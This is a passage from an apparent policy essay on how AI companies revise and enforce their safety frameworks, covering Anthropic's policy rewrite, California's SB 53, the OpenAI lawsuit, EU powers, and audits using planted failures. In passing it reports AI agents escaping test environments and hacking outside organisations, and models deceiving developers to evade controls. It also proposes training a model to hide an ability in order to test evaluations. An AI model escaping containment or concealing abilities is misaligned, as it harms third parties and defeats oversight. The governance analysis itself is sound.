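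The argument from competition also looks weaker since OpenAI's pauses. In late July OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks without waiting for its competitors, and on September 1 it announced that it still planned to release Astra soon. This shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause, and version 3 contains no commitment to do even that. OpenAI's example doesn't refute Karnofsky, though, since the old policy could have required a halt of months or years.

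Anthropic's own review gives another reason to keep some firm rules. In it, the company says the old policy made safeguards a requirement for launching models, and that this pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological content. The requirements that worked were demanding but achievable. That supports replacing the impossible ones with rules that can still stop a launch.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

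The first thing to check about a revision is how soon the old rule would have applied. Suppose justified revisions are equally likely at any time in the two years before the rule applies, but half of evasive ones come in the last two weeks. Only about one in 52 justified revisions would fall in those two weeks, so an evasive revision is 26 times as likely as a justified one to come then.

That exaggerates the evidence, because people preparing to follow a rule read it closely and find its mistakes. If a fifth of justified revisions also come in the last two weeks, the ratio falls to 2.5. A late change should therefore prompt questions, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the change was justified.

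| Question | Security standard, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon would the old rule have applied? | In eight days | Not yet for most of it, perhaps soon for AI research |
| What reasons did the company give? | A changelog entry | A long public defense, including faults in its own process |
| Who had to approve it? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |
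| What replaced the old rule? | A narrower standard | Risk Reports, public goals and some outside review |

Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. This is true of most of them, but one of the thresholds it removed was for the ability to automate AI research, and the company had just admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do this. The timing was better than in May 2025, though not as good as the company suggests.

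A company's reasons for rewriting a rule are more informative if they commit it to something. Anthropic argued that it can't maintain strong safeguards alone, which implies that it should be willing to adopt them when others do. Version 3 promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if strong evidence shows that they work better at a similar cost. OpenAI's compulsory monitoring of training runs may be an early test of that promise. If it proves more effective than Anthropic's monitoring and Anthropic doesn't try to match it, Anthropic's argument about competition will look like an excuse.

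Both changes, a small edit and a complete reversal, needed the same board approval. That approval would be a stronger safeguard if someone who gains nothing from a release had to agree, or if a looser rule took effect only after a delay. With a 90-day delay, Anthropic could have made the May 2025 edit, but Claude Opus 4 would still have had to meet the old standard or get a waiver.

The replacement rule is usually the best evidence of whether a change is good, because a company can write good reasons for a bad change. One way to judge the replacement is to take the next decision the old rule would have affected and ask what could now stop it. After the May 2025 edit, a weakness in protection against skilled insiders could no longer stop it. Under version 3, the decision depends mostly on the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with more public explanation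 than before.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be a harder case. The company began it just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds, which is the most suspicious time to change the rules. But most of the practices it plans to add are stricter than the old text, including monitoring during training and stronger evidence of alignment. If the new version keeps the duty to halt development at the Critical level and adds a duty to stop after an incident, the timing won't matter much. If it drops the duty to halt, the new safeguards would have to be strong enough to make up for it.

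## Laws, audits and tests that show whether a gate works

A company that writes, applies and revises its own safety rules can also decide whether it has kept them. California partly changed this on January 1, 2026, when a law known as SB 53 took effect. The law still lets each AI developer write its own safety framework, but legally requires the developer to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea as trusting the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims.

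### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The act doesn't set danger thresholds or require a company to stop work when a model reaches one.

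| Subject | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers | Before or at release |
| Changed framework | Publish the new text and a justification | Within 30 days |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
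| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority | Within 24 hours |

A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that breaks its framework, misses a report or misleads the public faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

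Pausing a training run could cost a large developer $1 million in idle chips within hours, so the penalty alone won't make it delay a model. A lawsuit that exposes internal documents is probably a stronger deterrent.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but no injuries have been reported. The breach might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

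SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses.

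These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer with other duties who happens to find an outdated test would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list of recipients to whom employees can make protected reports, so the new protections might not cover a researcher whose employer objects to what they told METR.

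### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's reply.

The dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and uses as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of danger for each except manipulation. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned the model a tier in any category.

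OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document shows how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The top cyber tier is worded almost the same as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had publicly assigned to Astra, and the middle tier for weapons closely resembles the High level. Anyone can work out the missing tiers by comparing the two documents.

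The answer is weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no such category, though it does cover AI that speeds up AI research, which is one part of the problem. Astra's system card also reports tests for deception, and OpenAI could argue that these amount to a loss-of-control assessment.

OpenAI could also point out that it promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory". But the same document says, without the "where appropriate and practicable" condition, that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The company would also find it awkward to argue that assessing loss of control was inappropriate for a model it released weeks after other models had escaped from a test.

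I think the Midas Project has a weak case on cyberattacks and weapons but a fairly strong one on loss of control. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, mainly over the Hugging Face breach. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that his department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

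On November 16, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

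The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could still matter to the case. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company promised, so a vague safety framework would be no defense if running dangerous models in a leaky test environment endangered the public.

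Bonta also wants a court order to stop the risky activities. The order could affect OpenAI's engineers much more than a penalty would, because it would create a gate that the company couldn't waive or rewrite on its own.

### Europe's powers

The European Union can punish a developer much more severely. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and restrict their sale or order them off the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

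OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the EU's code of practice, and its board oversees the work. OpenAI has promised to draft and carry out a plan to correct the problem if it finds it hasn't kept to its framework under the code, but it makes no matching promise for California.

The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations.

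The Commission may find these cases hard to pursue. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against an unsafe release but perhaps not against unsafe training or testing before it, which is where the damage happened in 2026. The Hugging Face breach also took place about three weeks before the Commission's new powers began.

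### Who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports

Regulators see only part of what happens inside a company, so some developers invite outside reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the Trust must approve them. Even with that approval, a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It would be safer for the Trust to choose the reviewers and for Anthropic to be able to object only over conflicts of interest.

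Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement of the change what reviewers can see beyond the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a bad argument but not an omitted test result. The test logs would let the reviewer check whether each test ran on the right version of the model, and access to the model would let them repeat the most important tests.

Reviewers would also need to know how staff use the model inside the company. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the GovAI researcher Alan Chan doubts that labs' published tests represent how the labs have used their models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring used on public versions. A reviewer would learn little about that danger from a report on the public version.

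The reviewers would have to read much of the evidence themselves, because the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Chan. A Risk Report can also come out after a model is already in use, so a review of it may be too late to stop that model.

According to the California State Assembly, a July 2025 version of the state's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final act requires companies only to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

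The delay had a practical reason. In a critique of OpenAI's regulatory proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that outside audits depend on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. This is a serious obstacle to auditing whether a model is safe, but much less of one to auditing whether a gate binds, because an auditor can do most of that with dates, records and a few deliberate tests.

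### When a gate never blocks anything

Suppose two companies each made 40 releases in two years, and neither company's final gate blocked any of them. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the final gate blocked | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Models that teams repaired or dropped after an earlier test | 9 | 0 |
| Waivers | 2 | 0 |
| Usual time between complete evidence and launch | 12 days | 1 day |
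| Planted failures that the gate caught | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Company A's gate seems to work so well that teams fix problems before reaching it. Company B's gate does almost nothing, though its record looks cleaner because it has no waivers. A report that gave only the number of blocked releases would make the two look identical.

A planted failure is a faulty submission made on purpose to see whether the gate stops it. For example, an auditor could attach a passing score to the wrong checkpoint, remove a required test or submit an expired record. Only a few people would know about the test, and a separate control would prevent the model from actually being released.

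Planted failures show whether a gate works much faster than ordinary releases do. Suppose an outsider thinks a gate is equally likely to work or to be empty. Suppose also that one release in 100 has a serious fault, and that a working gate catches 90% of these while an empty gate catches none. A working gate would then go 40 releases without blocking anything about 70% of the time (0.991^40), and an empty one always would. Seeing no blocks in 40 releases therefore lowers the chance that the gate works only from 50% to 41%. If the gate then catches one planted failure, the chance rises to 86%, even allowing a one-in-ten chance that an empty gate would catch it by luck.

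A gate that blocks things often can still miss much of what it should stop, so a count of blocks can make it look more effective than it is. American airport screeners found more than 2,000 guns in carry-on bags in 2014. The following year, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A developer could test whether its evaluation procedure detects danger by training a copy of a model to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, then giving it to the evaluation team without warning. Submitting faulty paperwork would test only whether staff follow the procedure. If the team follows every step and still clears the model, the company has found means-ends decoupling, meaning that staff follow the procedure but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The company then needs a better test rather than stricter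 enforcement.

Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose a gate blocks 30 training runs in a year and managers let 27 continue. The managers may be ignoring good warnings, or most of the warnings may be wrong. Someone outside the team should review a sample of the 27 to find out which. Planted failures also help, because a manager who overrides the block on one has clearly approved a run that should have stopped.

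The time between the evidence arriving and the launch shows whether approvers can realistically refuse. If repeating a failed test takes five days and the results arrive two days before launch, any failure forces a delay or a waiver. The company should measure how long before launch the approvers had the evidence, and compare that with the time needed to fix a problem and repeat a test.

OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical only two days before the release, but it had acted on its first doubts nearly four weeks earlier. The date of the formal decision can therefore be misleading, so an auditor should also ask when people first acted on the evidence. People outside the company may have no time to review the developer's report before release, since SB 53 lets the developer publish it at the moment of release.

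A company that knows which numbers its auditor will check may start to manipulate them. It could split one waiver into several "clarifications", or test the gate with planted failures that anyone would notice. An outsider should choose at least some of the planted failures and look at all the measures together, because a good record is harder to fake on all of them.

### Does liability make policies vaguer?

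A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and the company has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one at each of its ten releases a year. It would break about four a year and risk up to $4 million in penalties. If the promises were vague instead, it might be impossible to prove that the company had broken any of them.

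An earlier dispute supports this worry. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with a high cyber risk. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It argued that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and said it believed the model couldn't. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026). Whoever was right, clearer wording would have made this defense harder.

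The document that OpenAI wrote for regulators three months later is full of hedges such as "as appropriate", but it covers loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't. Legal pressure seems to have made OpenAI's commitments broader but weaker.

Liability can't be the only cause of vague policies, because the policies were vague before it existed. Stelling and colleagues published their low grades before SB 53 took effect, and found many parts of the frameworks missing or poorly specified. The companies had other reasons to be vague, including uncertainty about how to measure the risks.

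The best remedy is to require frameworks to cover certain points without dictating what they say about them. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. The state could require every framework to specify all five parts of a gate for each threshold, from the condition to the exception rule. A company could still choose its own tests and pass marks, but it would have to give the job title of the person who decides.

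Courts could also discourage companies from writing ambiguous safety promises. In contract disputes, they often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which might support a similar approach to safety frameworks. If courts gave unclear promises their stricter meaning by default, companies would gain little by leaving them unclear.

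A company also needs a way to admit that it has missed a precise target, or it will stop setting precise targets. SB 53 already bases the size of a penalty on the severity of the violation. The attorney general could announce that a breach will count as much less severe if the company published a waiver at the time, with its reasons and an end date, than if it concealed the breach.
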